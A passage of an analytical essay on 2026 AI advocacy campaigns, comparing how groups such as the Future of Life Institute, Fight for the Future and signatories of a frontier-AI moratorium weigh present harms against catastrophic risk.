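The Future of Life Institute's spending is stronger evidence of its priorities. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, aimed at Americans "already feeling AI's impact" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Although it worries about superintelligence, it was paying to draw attention to AI's present effects. This may be tactical, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children persuade Americans better than messages about extinction. Even so, the advertisements could increase public concern about present harms.

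### Mentioning a harm and asking for a remedy

Other campaigns mention present harms without asking anyone to remedy them. The website for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* mentions scams, deepfakes, surveillance and artists who have to compete with copies of themselves. The statement for visitors to sign calls only for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers. A slowdown might limit future deepfakes, but it wouldn't compensate artists or help people already humiliated by a deepfake.

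Consumer groups have also supported demands that leave out present harms. In September, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter to senators, which describes the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories wanted binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They named child safety as a further priority but did not mention discrimination, although a Public Citizen lawyer had criticised a federal bill in June for ignoring it.

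The letter was about a law on frontier AI, and Public Citizen could campaign against discrimination elsewhere, so this apparent displacement within a single organisation may not be real. The signatories' demand to preserve strong state laws would also help protect laws on biased software, so a letter about catastrophic risk could benefit people who suffer discrimination.

### Rights groups that fear the future

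Some rights groups now make arguments that critics of the 2023 pause letter rejected. The American digital rights group Fight for the Future published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) on 14 September, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a pause. The group's director, Evan Greer, said people shouldn't trust "self-interested billionaires" to write policy, but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous.

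Greer wanted regulation that would hold companies accountable "for the harm they've already done, while also preventing future harm". She warned of killing with AI and damage by swarms of AI agents, and called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". She accepted much of the alarm about AI but rejected the companies' claim to leadership. In 2023, many critics had treated the alarm and that claim as ideas to be accepted or rejected together.

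In her short statement, Greer didn't specify which past harms companies should answer for or how. She also opposed rules that would undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. That condition could divide her from safety campaigners, since some people who fear misuse want to restrict the open release of the most capable models.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that competitors, governments and advocates have pushed back. One critic it cites thinks the talk of doom is meant to distract people.

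In October, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. Their demand was similar to that of the pause letter three years earlier. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) shows that members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression, took part.

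A moratorium on frontier AI would mainly prevent future harm. It could spare a town a new data centre, but a welfare office could keep using its faulty scoring tool, and free-expression groups would still face governments that use existing AI to censor people.

The call also shows that rights advocates disagree, mainly over whether to seek one worldwide limit or rely on a collection of smaller measures. A global moratorium would need some way to stop companies in every major country, whereas MAP-AI argued against a comprehensive treaty and a single regulator.

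### Signatures and influence

Signing a letter takes almost no time or money, and nobody has to give up one cause to sign for another. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation, endorsed both the moratorium and the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and it still campaigns for freedom of expression. The call names systematic human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. These examples show that advocates can hold both concerns, but finding out whether work on one has reduced work on the other would require data on budgets and staff time.

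Letters are even weaker evidence of influence on policy, because their authors often support something that powerful people already want. The evaluators wrote *Minimum Conditions* after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. If companies now admit them, the letter may have shaped the terms of access, but it wasn't the source of the idea. If Washington takes up the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, it will be hard to separate the employees' influence from that of the companies that endorsed them.

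Famous supporters don't guarantee results either. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Red Lines call, and Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories wanted an international agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, the Paris Call was still voluntary.
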